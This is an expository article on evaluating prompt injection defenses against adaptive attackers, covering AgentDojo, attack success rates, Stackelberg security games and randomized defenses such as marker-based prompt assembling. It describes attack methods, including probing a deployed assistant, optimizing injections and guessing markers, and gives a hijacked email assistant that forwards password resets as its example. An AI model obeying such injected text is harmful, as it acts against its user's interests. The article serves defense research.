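# Scoring Prompt Injection Defenses Against Attackers Who Adapt to Them

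## Prompt injection, attack success rates and the order of moves

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker puts instructions in material that the software will read as data, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The attack succeeds when the model acts on those instructions against the wishes of the user or the company that operates the software. Prompt injection matters most for AI agents, which are LLMs connected to tools, because they can send messages, edit files or move money.

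Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's mail. One message, which a stranger wrote to target the assistant, tells it to forward any password-reset emails to an outside address and delete the originals. A sound assistant would mention the odd email in its summary, while a hijacked one would follow the instructions and produce a summary that looks normal. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives a similar example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the attacker hides the instructions in an online PDF and the assistant deletes the user's messages.

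Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts the model should obey. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted commands with untrusted input. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the database its commands and its data separately, but nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate the two inside a language model.

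The practical damage from prompt injection is hard to measure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners ranked it first for the third year running on the list of LLM risks kept by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. A ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this difference to security teams working hard to stop injection, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but practitioners could also be overrating the threat, and the incident record is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Researchers therefore attack the defenses in simulated settings and count how often the attacks succeed.

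### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the person typing to the system tries to override the operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, the instructions come from a third party and arrive in data that the system retrieves, as in the email example. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. Some of their attacks relied on the model retrieving planted text. For example, text hidden from human visitors to a web page steered the Bing assistant when it read the page. An attacker can also send the text by email or trick users into pasting it in themselves. Greshake and colleagues also pointed out that an email assistant that can read and send mail could spread an injection from one inbox to the next, like a computer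 worm. In recent research, "prompt injection" mostly refers to the indirect form.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although the techniques overlap. A jailbreaker is a user who wants the model to produce something its vendor forbids, such as instructions for a weapon, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection because they see embarrassing chatbot output as the model vendor's problem rather than theirs.

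Many prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks because their outcome is plain, such as whether the assistant forwarded the password resets. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that whether a jailbroken answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, and that researchers often leave this judgment to another language model, which an attack may also fool.

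### Families of defense

Prompting defenses add wording around the untrusted text, such as markers at its start and end, or a repetition of the user's request after it. Training defenses teach the model, usually with examples of attacks, to ignore instructions found in data. Detection defenses use a separate classifier to screen incoming text and block whatever resembles an attack. Secret checks rely on something the attacker cannot know, such as a random code word that the model must repeat after reading the data. If the code word is missing, the check treats this as a sign that injected text has taken over. Restrictions limit what the agent can do, by withholding tools or controlling where data may flow, so that a fooled model can do less harm.

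Operators often combine several of these. OWASP's advice leans toward restrictions. When the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced its 2026 list, its founder Steve Wilson urged developers to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls around what it can reach.

### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Many experiments in this field run on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It has four environments: an office suite with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives the test scenarios. The office suite has 40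 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 scenarios, and the four environments together have 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) puts the current total at over 900.

In each scenario, the agent works through the user's task and at some point reads a tool result that contains the injection. Fixed code then checks the simulated world to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

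The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of scenarios in which the attacker achieves their goal. If an attack succeeds in 63 of 629 scenarios, the ASR is about 10%. Some researchers report the complement, the attack resistance rate, which would be about 90% here. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes when it isn't under attack, since an agent that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested raised so many false alarms that the agent's ordinary performance fell significantly.

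A low ASR can have causes other than a good defense. The model may be too weak to carry out the attacker's task even when it tries to follow the injected instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested this as the reason more capable models tended to be easier to attack in their tests. The attacker's goal may also be hard to achieve. Against GPT-4o without added defenses, their attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack scenarios, but never in the travel task that required booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing out the user's personal information.

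A low ASR can also result from a weak attack. One defense in the same study was a tool filter. Before the model sees any untrusted data, it picks the tools it needs for the user's task and loses access to the rest. The filter brought the ASR down to 7.5%. But in 17% of the scenarios, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attacker's. The filter gives no protection in those scenarios even when it works as intended, so part of the gap between 7.5% and 17% reflects the attack's failures. A better attack could close some of that gap without bypassing the filter.

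An ASR measures one defense against one attack, so the choice of attack matters as much as the choice of defense. In a static attack, the evaluator fixes the attack before the defense is chosen and does not change it in response. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimizes the attack against the particular defense under test. Debenedetti and colleagues argued from the start that static attacks were an unsatisfactory test because it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any specific attack. For example, a filter that deletes the exact sentences in a benchmark would have an ASR of zero on that benchmark but would stop almost no other attackers.

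Given several attacks, AgentDojo can count a scenario as lost if any of them succeeds, which imitates an attacker who picks the best wording for each case. Choosing among four known wordings in this way raised success against GPT-4o by about another 10% over the best single wording. Adding attacks to the set cannot lower the attack success rate. This is still a weak form of adaptation, because all four wordings existed beforehand.

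Static tests also no longer distinguish between models. Kurakin and colleagues write that by mid-2025 fixed attack texts had stopped working on the leading models of the time. A collection of attacks can also never be complete. Rando and colleagues contrast this with older work on image classifiers, where researchers could limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and then search within that limit. No comparable limit exists for what a stranger may write in an email. Sampling error aside, a measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the success rate of the strongest attack, which may be much higher.

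### What the attacker can see and spend

An adaptive attacker's success rate depends partly on access, meaning what the attacker can see of the system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how a small change in the input would alter any internal value. A black-box attacker with scores can submit inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and so can tell whether a failed attempt came close. An attacker with outputs only sees just the final text or action. Access is separate from knowledge of the design, since an attacker may have read a full description of a defense and still see only its outputs.

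Debenedetti and colleagues tested how naming the user and the model in the injected message affected an attack's success. A message with no names succeeded in 45.8% of scenarios and one with both names right in 47.7%, a negligible gain. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. An attacker who is unsure of the names therefore does better to leave them out or find them out first.

The attack budget is how many queries and how much computation, money or human time the attacker may use on a target. A static attack that gets one try per scenario has about the smallest budget possible. At the other end of the range, Kurakin and colleagues let a group of cooperating AI agents make up to 320 test calls per scenario to find a wording that worked.

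The number of attempts an attacker can make matters because they lose little when one fails. Willison scorns products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.95, independently of the others, an attacker who sends one email gets through 5% of the time. With 14 emails the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or just over half, and with 50 it is about 92%. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that catches a message will probably catch it again, so resending it works less often than these figures suggest, though an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than them.

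Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large computing budget because they want to know whether a defense holds, not how much it costs to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day lacks the kind of security that cryptography offers. The operator of an email assistant might reasonably care about the cost too, because few attackers will spend $1,000 to break into an inbox worth $10. An ASR can inform either concern if it is reported with the attacker's budget.

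### Kerckhoffs's principle and probing

The assumption that the attacker knows the defense is older than computers. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that the system should not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents can change at will, has to stay hidden. He required this because telegraphy had created a need for ciphers in the field, where the enemy could capture equipment and codebooks. An army can replace a captured key in minutes, whereas replacing a cipher system means new equipment and training for every user.

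Most prompt injection defenses have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. The wording of a protective prompt, or the parameters of a trained model, is the system itself, so once an attacker understands it, the operator has no small secret to replace. A secret check comes closest because it can use a new code word for every request. But an attacker can still know that a code word exists and write an injection that lets the model repeat it.

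An operator who publishes nothing about a defense makes the attacker's work harder, but the defense won't stay hidden for long if the product is open to the public. The attacker can open an account, send test emails to their own inbox and watch what the assistant does with them. Each test reveals at least whether the attack worked, and Kurakin and colleagues describe methods that use only this feedback to train a small attacking model by trial and error. Attacks found this way also transfer reasonably well between target models, so even an agent that outsiders cannot reach, such as a company's internal assistant, gets limited protection from being private if it runs on a widely sold model.

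Providers can make probing harder by limiting queries, closing suspicious accounts and changing the defense without notice. Rando and colleagues note that such silent updates keep researchers from knowing which version of a system they tested, and attackers have the same problem. But the provider still deploys each new version first, and attackers can then study it.

A defense's score can depend heavily on whether the attacker moves before or after the defender. One prompting defense in the AgentDojo study repeats the user's request after every tool result. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it worked reasonably well against their own attack, but predicted that it would fail against an injection written with the repetition in mind. Nasr and colleagues later measured an ASR as low as 1% for this defense with the benchmark's static attacks, and above 95% with an adaptive one. Both measurements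 are correct, but they assume different orders of moves. Game theorists use the term Stackelberg game for a contest in which one side commits and the other responds after seeing that choice. A deployed defense is the side that commits, so the adaptive figure describes it better when attackers can study it first.

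## The theory of committing first to a strategy the opponent can observe

Stackelberg games are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analyzed a market in which one firm, the leader, sets its output before its only competitor, the follower. The leader can profit from moving first because the follower has to take the leader's output as given and serve only the remaining demand. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Thomas Schelling with working out in 1960 that such a commitment helps only if the leader cannot take it back and the follower reliably learns of it.

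### What a leader gains by committing

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. When two players move at the same time, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In a Stackelberg game, only the follower has to play a best response. The leader may commit to an action that they would want to change once the follower has replied, and this commitment can leave them better off.

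*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012), an article about a system that schedules US Coast Guard patrols, illustrates this with a small game. The leader chooses a or b, and the follower chooses c or d. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader should play a, which gives the leader a payoff one higher than b whatever the follower plays. The follower can work this out and plays c. The pair (a, c) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 3.

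If the leader commits to b and the follower sees it, the follower does better with d, which gives the follower 2 instead of 0, and the leader gets 4. The leader would then like to switch back to a and get 5. But a follower who thought the leader could still switch would return to c, so the gain depends on the leader being unable to switch.

The leader can do better still with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. The follower knows the probabilities but not which action the leader will draw. If the leader plays a with probability p, the follower expects p from c and 2(1 − p) from d, so it prefers d when p is below 2/3. Against d, the leader expects 5p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + p, which is 4.5 for an even mix and 4.66 for p = 0.66. Once p exceeds 2/3, the follower switches to c and the leader gets at most 3.

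At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent. The leader gets 14/3, or about 4.67, if the follower chooses d, but only 8/3 if the follower chooses c. A leader who expects the worst from ties therefore has no best strategy, since 0.666 is better than 0.66, 0.6666 is better than 0.666, and so on, but 2/3 itself gives only 8/3. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. With this assumption, the leader's best commitment and the follower's reply form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), which here gives the leader 14/3.

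The same calculation works for larger games. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), take each possible reply in turn, find the leader's best mixture among those that make this reply optimal for the follower, and keep the best result. In the small game, the best mixture that leads to c is pure a, worth 3, and the best that leads to d is the 2/3 mix, worth 14/3. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that the problem is NP-hard when the leader doesn't know which of several types of follower they face. No known algorithm solves all large cases of an NP-hard problem efficiently.

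A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The leader can always commit to their Nash equilibrium strategy, and may do better with another. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved a stronger result that also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. They found that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in almost all games, including the small game. There, the leader can get as close to 14/3 as they like without relying on a tie, so no equilibrium gives them less. Von Stengel and Zamir's later paper, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), extends the analysis and fully covers the exceptional games.

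The follower doesn't necessarily gain from seeing the leader's strategy. The follower gets 1 in the Nash equilibrium above but only 2/3 against the 2/3 mix, and would be better off if the leader knew that the follower couldn't see the strategy.

### Security games and ties

A security game is a Stackelberg game in which the defender has too few resources, such as patrols or checkpoints, to guard every target at once. A pure strategy assigns the resources to particular targets, and a mixed strategy randomizes over these assignments. A target's coverage is the probability that a resource will be there when an attack comes. The attacker learns the coverages but not the day's assignment, and picks one target.

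*Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), describes the usual assumptions. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker attacks and whether a resource covers it. Covering a target always makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss, because a target may be valuable to the defender but of little interest to the attacker.

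Their example has four targets and two resources, each of which can cover any one target. The coverages therefore add up to 2.

| Target | Defender's payoff if covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff if covered / uncovered | Coverage in the SSE | Defender's expected payoff if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 1/2 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 1/3 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 1/2 | −1.50 |
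| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 2/3 | −4.67 |

If no target were covered, the attacker would choose target 4, which is worth 10 to them. The defender raises coverage of target 4 until attacking it has an expected value of 4, the same as target 3. The defender then has to raise coverage of both together until target 2 is equally attractive, and then of all three until target 1 is too. The two resources run out just as all four targets reach an expected value of zero. At target 4, for example, the attacker expects 2/3 × (−5) + 1/3 × 10 = 0.

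The attacker is now indifferent among all four targets, but the defender loses 0.5 on average from an attack on target 1 and about 4.67 from an attack on target 4. The SSE assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor by choosing target 1, so the defender's expected payoff is −0.5.

Sinha and colleagues give the standard reply, which goes back to von Stengel and Zamir. The defender can usually make the favorable choice strictly better for the attacker by changing the coverage very slightly. If the defender lowers the coverage of target 1 from 50% to 49%, an attack there becomes worth 0.02 to the attacker, while the other targets are still worth no more than zero. A rational attacker then chooses target 1 out of self-interest, and the defender gets −0.51, only 0.01 less than if the attacker had broken the tie in the defender's favor.

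However, the reply assumes that the attacker can estimate coverage very accurately. Suppose the defender leaves the other coverages alone, and an attacker who has watched the patrols estimates target 4's coverage at 66.4% when it is really 66.7%. Target 4 then looks worth 0.04 to them, twice as much as target 1, so they attack it. A larger adjustment would still work with larger errors, but it would leave target 1 more exposed.

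The reply can also fail when the attacker observes the defender's strategy perfectly. Suppose an air marshal who takes a flight out must also take the return flight, so both flights always have the same coverage. If the attacker values the two flights equally, they stay tied however often the marshal travels. If the defender would lose 1 from an attack on the outbound flight and 10 from an attack on the return, no small change in coverage will steer the attacker toward the outbound flight. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2019) raised this problem. It showed that the SSE can overstate the payoff the defender is able to secure when resource assignments are constrained, and proposed judging a strategy by the payoff it guarantees. This seems right for a defender who bears the losses. A score that assumes ties break in the defender's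 favor should at least come with a demonstration that the defender can make them break that way.

### Why the defender randomizes

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. The follower's best response is therefore always the reply that hurts the leader most, so the leader should choose the mixture with the smallest worst-case loss. Ties between the follower's best replies don't matter, because the leader loses the same amount whichever one the follower picks.

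In a zero-sum game, the leader's best mixed strategy is the same one they would choose if both players moved simultaneously. According to John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee by committing first to a mixed strategy equals the lowest the opponent could hold them to by committing first. A defender who follows this minimax strategy minimizes the attacker's best expected payoff, and therefore neither gains nor loses by publishing the probabilities.

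Publishing a pure strategy can leave a defender worse off than publishing only the probabilities of a randomized one. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, distinguish an attacker who sees where the sensors are from one who knows only the probabilities of each placement. In their simplest case, two separate routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. The defender gets 1 for a detected intrusion and −1 for an undetected one. If the attacker can see the sensor, they take the other route and the defender always gets −1. If the defender places the sensor by coin toss and the attacker knows the odds but not the result, the sensor catches half the intrusions on each route and the defender averages 0.

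Pure commitment can help the leader, as it did in the first game, where the players' interests partly coincided and committing raised the leader's payoff from 3 to 4. But when their interests are opposed, an attacker who can see a fixed defense can choose any gap it leaves. The defender can protect itself only by leaving no serious gaps or by continually moving them.

### When the attacker may not be watching

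A defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has observed the defense. The defender should play the Stackelberg strategy if the attacker has observed it, and perhaps a Nash strategy otherwise. The two strategies differ in the first game, where the Nash leader always plays a and the Stackelberg leader plays it two-thirds of the time. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues (2010) asked whether defenders in security games face the same dilemma. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) treated the question more fully in a longer article of the same title.

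They found that the dilemma disappears in many security games. If a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them, every SSE strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. Airport checkpoints satisfy this condition because each covers a single place. The Nash equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy for the defender is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker, so the defender needn't guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

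The proof compares the defender's commitment with a minimax strategy. Suppose a commitment gives the attacker a higher payoff than minimax would. The minimax strategy must then cover each of the targets the attacker prefers under that commitment more heavily. Starting from minimax, the defender can reduce coverage of only these targets until they are slightly more attractive than the rest. The attacker still chooses from the same set, but every target in it has more coverage than under the original commitment. The defender is better off, so the original commitment can't have been optimal. An optimal commitment must therefore be a minimax strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues show separately that the defender's minimax and Nash strategies are the same in any security game.

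The defender's strategy is the same in the SSE and the Nash equilibrium, but the payoffs can differ. In the four-target example, coverages of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 are right whether or not the attacker is watching. In the SSE, the attacker hits target 1 and the defender gets −0.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker has to randomize so that the defender has no reason to move coverage from one target to another. The attacker therefore hits targets 1 and 2 about 41% of the time each, target 3 about 14% and target 4 about 5%, and the defender averages −1.32 with the same coverage.

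Air marshals are a harder case, because they must fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which a single patrol can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker has no interest in targets 3 and 4. To the attacker, target 1 is worth 5 uncovered and 2 covered, and target 2 is worth 4 uncovered and 3 covered. The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1, which is worth 9 or 10 to the defender depending on coverage, rather than target 2, which is worth −3 or −2.

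In the simultaneous game the defender has no reason to guard targets that nobody will attack, so the patrol always covers the first pair. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who can commit should send the patrol to the second pair half the time, which makes targets 1 and 2 both worth 3.5 to the attacker. Sending it there slightly more often than that makes the attacker choose target 1, which gives the defender about 9.5. If the attacker is not watching and hits target 2 anyway, the defender gets −2.5, only half a point worse than the Nash result. In this example the defender gains much more by assuming correctly that the attacker is watching than it loses if the assumption is wrong.

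When Korzhyk and colleagues generated games without the condition on smaller groups, the SSE strategy was nearly always still a Nash strategy if the attacker could hit only one target. It frequently was not if the attacker could hit several at once.

To compute an SSE strategy, the defender must also know what each target is worth to the attacker, whereas the attacker only has to observe the coverages and respond. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a Nash attacker needs to know the defender's payoffs too, an assumption they consider harder to justify in practice.

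An example from the same article shows how much the defender's payoff can depend on the attacker's aims. One guard must protect three targets that the attacker values equally, and the defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third, and 0 for a miss. The minimax strategy covers each target a third of the time. Covering the third target slightly less would draw a rational attacker there and earn the defender about 1 on average. But an attacker with other motives might choose the first target, which would earn the defender only about 1/3. A cautious defender could instead cover the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees an expected payoff of 6/11 whichever target is attacked. The minimax and cautious strategies would be the same in a zero-sum game, but here the defender has to decide how far to trust their model of the attacker.

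### When observation is slightly wrong

So far the follower has either seen the leader's strategy or not. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) considered a follower who has a small chance of misreading the leader's action, and concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

The first game shows why. Suppose the leader plans to commit to b, and the follower receives a report of the leader's action that is correct 99% of the time. A follower who is sure that the leader plays b will dismiss any report of a as an error and play d. The leader can then play a and collect 5 instead of 4, so the leader can't play b for certain in any equilibrium. If the follower is instead sure that the leader plays a, they play c whatever the report, and the leader has no reason to change. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is therefore the one from the simultaneous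 game, where the leader gets 3. The same argument holds if the report is correct 99.99% of the time.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. The noisy game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In the example, the leader plays b about 98% of the time. Reports of a are rare, but about two-thirds of them are now true, which makes the follower indifferent between c and d. After such a report, the follower plays c about 51% of the time, which is just enough punishment to make the leader indifferent between a and b. The leader's expected payoff is 3.99, almost the full 4.

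This equilibrium persists even when there is a good deal of noise. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example, which has the same structure, and found that the high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the report is correct at least 75% of the time. He also found a third equilibrium, in which the leader seldom chooses the committed action. Van Damme and Hurkens argued that rational players should settle on the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome, but an equilibrium's existence doesn't prove that people will reach it.

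Huck and Müller tested this with 120 economics students in Berlin, who played a similar game for money for five rounds, each against a new opponent. Each of the game's three versions had 20 leaders. With reports that were wrong 1% of the time, 13 leaders chose the commitment action in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. With perfect reports, it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom. Noise discouraged inexperienced leaders, as one would expect from Bagwell's argument, but most learned to commit anyway. This is fairly good evidence against the strong version of Bagwell's claim, though it comes from a few rounds of a very simple game.

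Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that almost every finite game has at least one equilibrium outcome that survives small amounts of noise, even with many leaders and followers. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of market games in which this result does not hold, because the payoffs depend on prices that other agents choose from a continuous range.

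A cost of observing the leader can undermine commitment just as noise can. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay even a small amount to check, and a leader whom nobody checks is free to do something else. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, such a cost reduces equilibrium payoffs in many standard games to what they would be if the leader's action were unobservable. The value of commitment returns if followers choose better options more often but not always, a pattern known as quantal response. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can pay for a more or less precise signal.

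Bagwell's problem arises because the leader would gain by secretly deviating from its commitment. A defender whose best commitment is also a Nash strategy has nothing to gain by deviating when the attacker plays the matching equilibrium strategy. Noise can still hurt the defender by sending the attacker to a target that is worse for the defender, as in the four-target example. In a zero-sum game, a minimax strategy removes this danger too, because it caps the attacker's expected payoff at the same level whether the attacker knows the probabilities exactly, roughly or not at all. The cap holds only if the attacker can neither see which action the defender has drawn nor discover it through repeated attempts before the defender draws again.

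## A prompt injection defense written as a leader's strategy

Prompt injection can be written as a Stackelberg game. The operator leads by picking a defense D. The attacker learns something about D and then picks an attack a. Running attack a against D in a set of test scenarios gives an attack success rate, ASR(D, a).

### The best-response attack success rate

A static score is ASR(D, a₀) for one fixed attack a₀. The best-response ASR is the rate that the strongest attacker of a stated kind would achieve:

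ASR*(D) = the maximum of ASR(D, a) over every attack a that the attacker's access and budget allow.

This formula applies the follower's best response from Stackelberg games to the success rate that AgentDojo and similar benchmarks measure. It is not standard in the prompt injection literature.

An attack in this definition can be a fixed text or a method, such as a program that reads a description of the defense, tries fifty wordings in each scenario and submits the best. If any text beats a defense, a lucky attacker could type it on the first try without using any of the budget, so a maximum over all possible texts would not depend on the budget. With a limited budget, the allowed attacks should therefore be methods that an attacker has some reason to choose given what they can see, not texts that nobody could have known would work.

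Each level of access has its own best-response ASR. More access can't lower that ASR, since attackers can ignore whatever they don't need. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) makes a similar comparison for computer network intrusions, solving the same game for an attacker who sees where the defender has placed detectors, one who has only probabilistic beliefs about their placement, and one who knows nothing. The first is the defender's worst case, and the last is the best.

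The success rate of the best attack that evaluators find is only a lower bound on ASR*, apart from sampling error. With 100 scenarios and a true success rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. An evaluator who tries many attacks on the same scenarios and reports the highest result also tends to overstate how well that attack works.

In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the same kind of bound for jailbreaks. Their best-response attacker chooses, for each harmful request, the disguise that the defense detects least often. An attacker who uses one disguise for everything, or who finds disguises by an imperfect search, faces an average of detection rates, which can't be lower than the lowest of those rates. The proof is brief and holds for any search method, but it doesn't show how far a particular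 search falls short of the best response.

### Two defenses and two attacks

Suppose an operator can choose between defenses A and B, and only two attacks exist. The numbers are invented.

| | ASR of attack 1 | ASR of attack 2 | Best-response ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Defense B | 70% | 20% | 70% |

A developer whose benchmark contains only attack 1 will measure attack success rates of 10% for A and 70% for B, and deploy A. Attackers who can study A will then use attack 2 and succeed in 80% of scenarios. They could have succeeded in only 70% against B, so B is the better choice if attackers adapt.

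The benchmark result is accurate, but the developer has used it to compare something it doesn't measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which AI system is safer similarly rest on comparisons of unlike quantities, or on numbers that measure the intended property badly. Their main example is jailbreaking.

The operator can do better than either defense alone by choosing between them at random. If the operator uses A with probability p, attack 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.6p and attack 2 with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. At p = 5/12, both attacks succeed 45% of the time. At any other value of p, one of them succeeds more often. Using A with probability 5/12 is therefore the minimax strategy for the table, and as in any zero-sum game, the attacker gains nothing from knowing the probabilities.

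The attacker does gain from knowing which defense was drawn. Suppose B makes the assistant noticeably slower, so attackers can tell which defense they face before they choose an attack. They then succeed 80% of the time against A and 70% against B, or about 74% on average, so the operator would be better off using B all the time.

Research on image classifiers supports randomizing a defense when the attacker gets a single attempt. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) shows that, in its model, for any deterministic classifier there is a randomized one with a lower worst-case error. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) lets the attacker randomize too, and proves that the resulting zero-sum game always has at least an approximate equilibrium.

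### Randomized defenses and repeated attempts

Attackers can often try again, which weakens a randomized defense. Suppose the operator redraws the defense for every message and each attempt has an independent 45% chance of success. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.55³, or about 17%, so the attacker has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that a given attack always has the same result against a given defense in a given scenario, so that only the draw is random. An attacker who keeps trying both attacks will eventually use each against both defenses, and so will win every scenario in which either attack beats either defense. That is at least 80% of scenarios, because attack 2 beats A in that many. If the operator always uses B, the same attacker wins between 70% and 90% of scenarios, depending on how much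 the successes of the two attacks overlap. The operator would also lose all of those scenarios under the random draw. Under these assumptions, an operator who faces unlimited attempts is never safer drawing between two defenses than always using one of them.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied this problem in image classifiers and called it the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. A randomized classifier that labels an image correctly with probability p gets it right N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, it labels all 100 of 100 attempts correctly only 37% of the time. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

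Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. In every setting they tried, an attacker who simply resubmitted images did better against the usual version than against one that reused the same noise. They also argue that randomness contributes little to such defenses, but their evidence is mixed. DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it, kept 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise but only 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating among just three patterns recovered the difference.

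*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt injection defense called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which also relies on randomness. For each request, it picks a random pair of markers from a list, places them around the untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who guesses the markers can make the injected text look as if it lies outside them.

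Wang and colleagues assume that a correct guess always succeeds and that a wrong one succeeds with some small probability q. If the attacker knows the list of n pairs, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/n + q(n − 1)/n. With 100 pairs and a q of 5%, that probability is 5.95%, and if attempts are independent, the attacker is more likely than not to succeed within 12 attempts. With 1,000 pairs and a q of 1%, the probability falls to 1.099%, and reaching even odds takes 63 attempts.

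Most of the 5.95% comes from q, so lengthening the list further would barely help. The value of q depends on the attack. Wang and colleagues estimated it with variants of the 20 strongest attacks in their collection, but an adaptive attacker would look for a text that works whatever the markers are. Wang and colleagues also measured ASRs from 1.83% on GPT-3.5 to 8.17% on Llama 3, but these are static scores too, based on 1,200 samples of 12 known attack methods.

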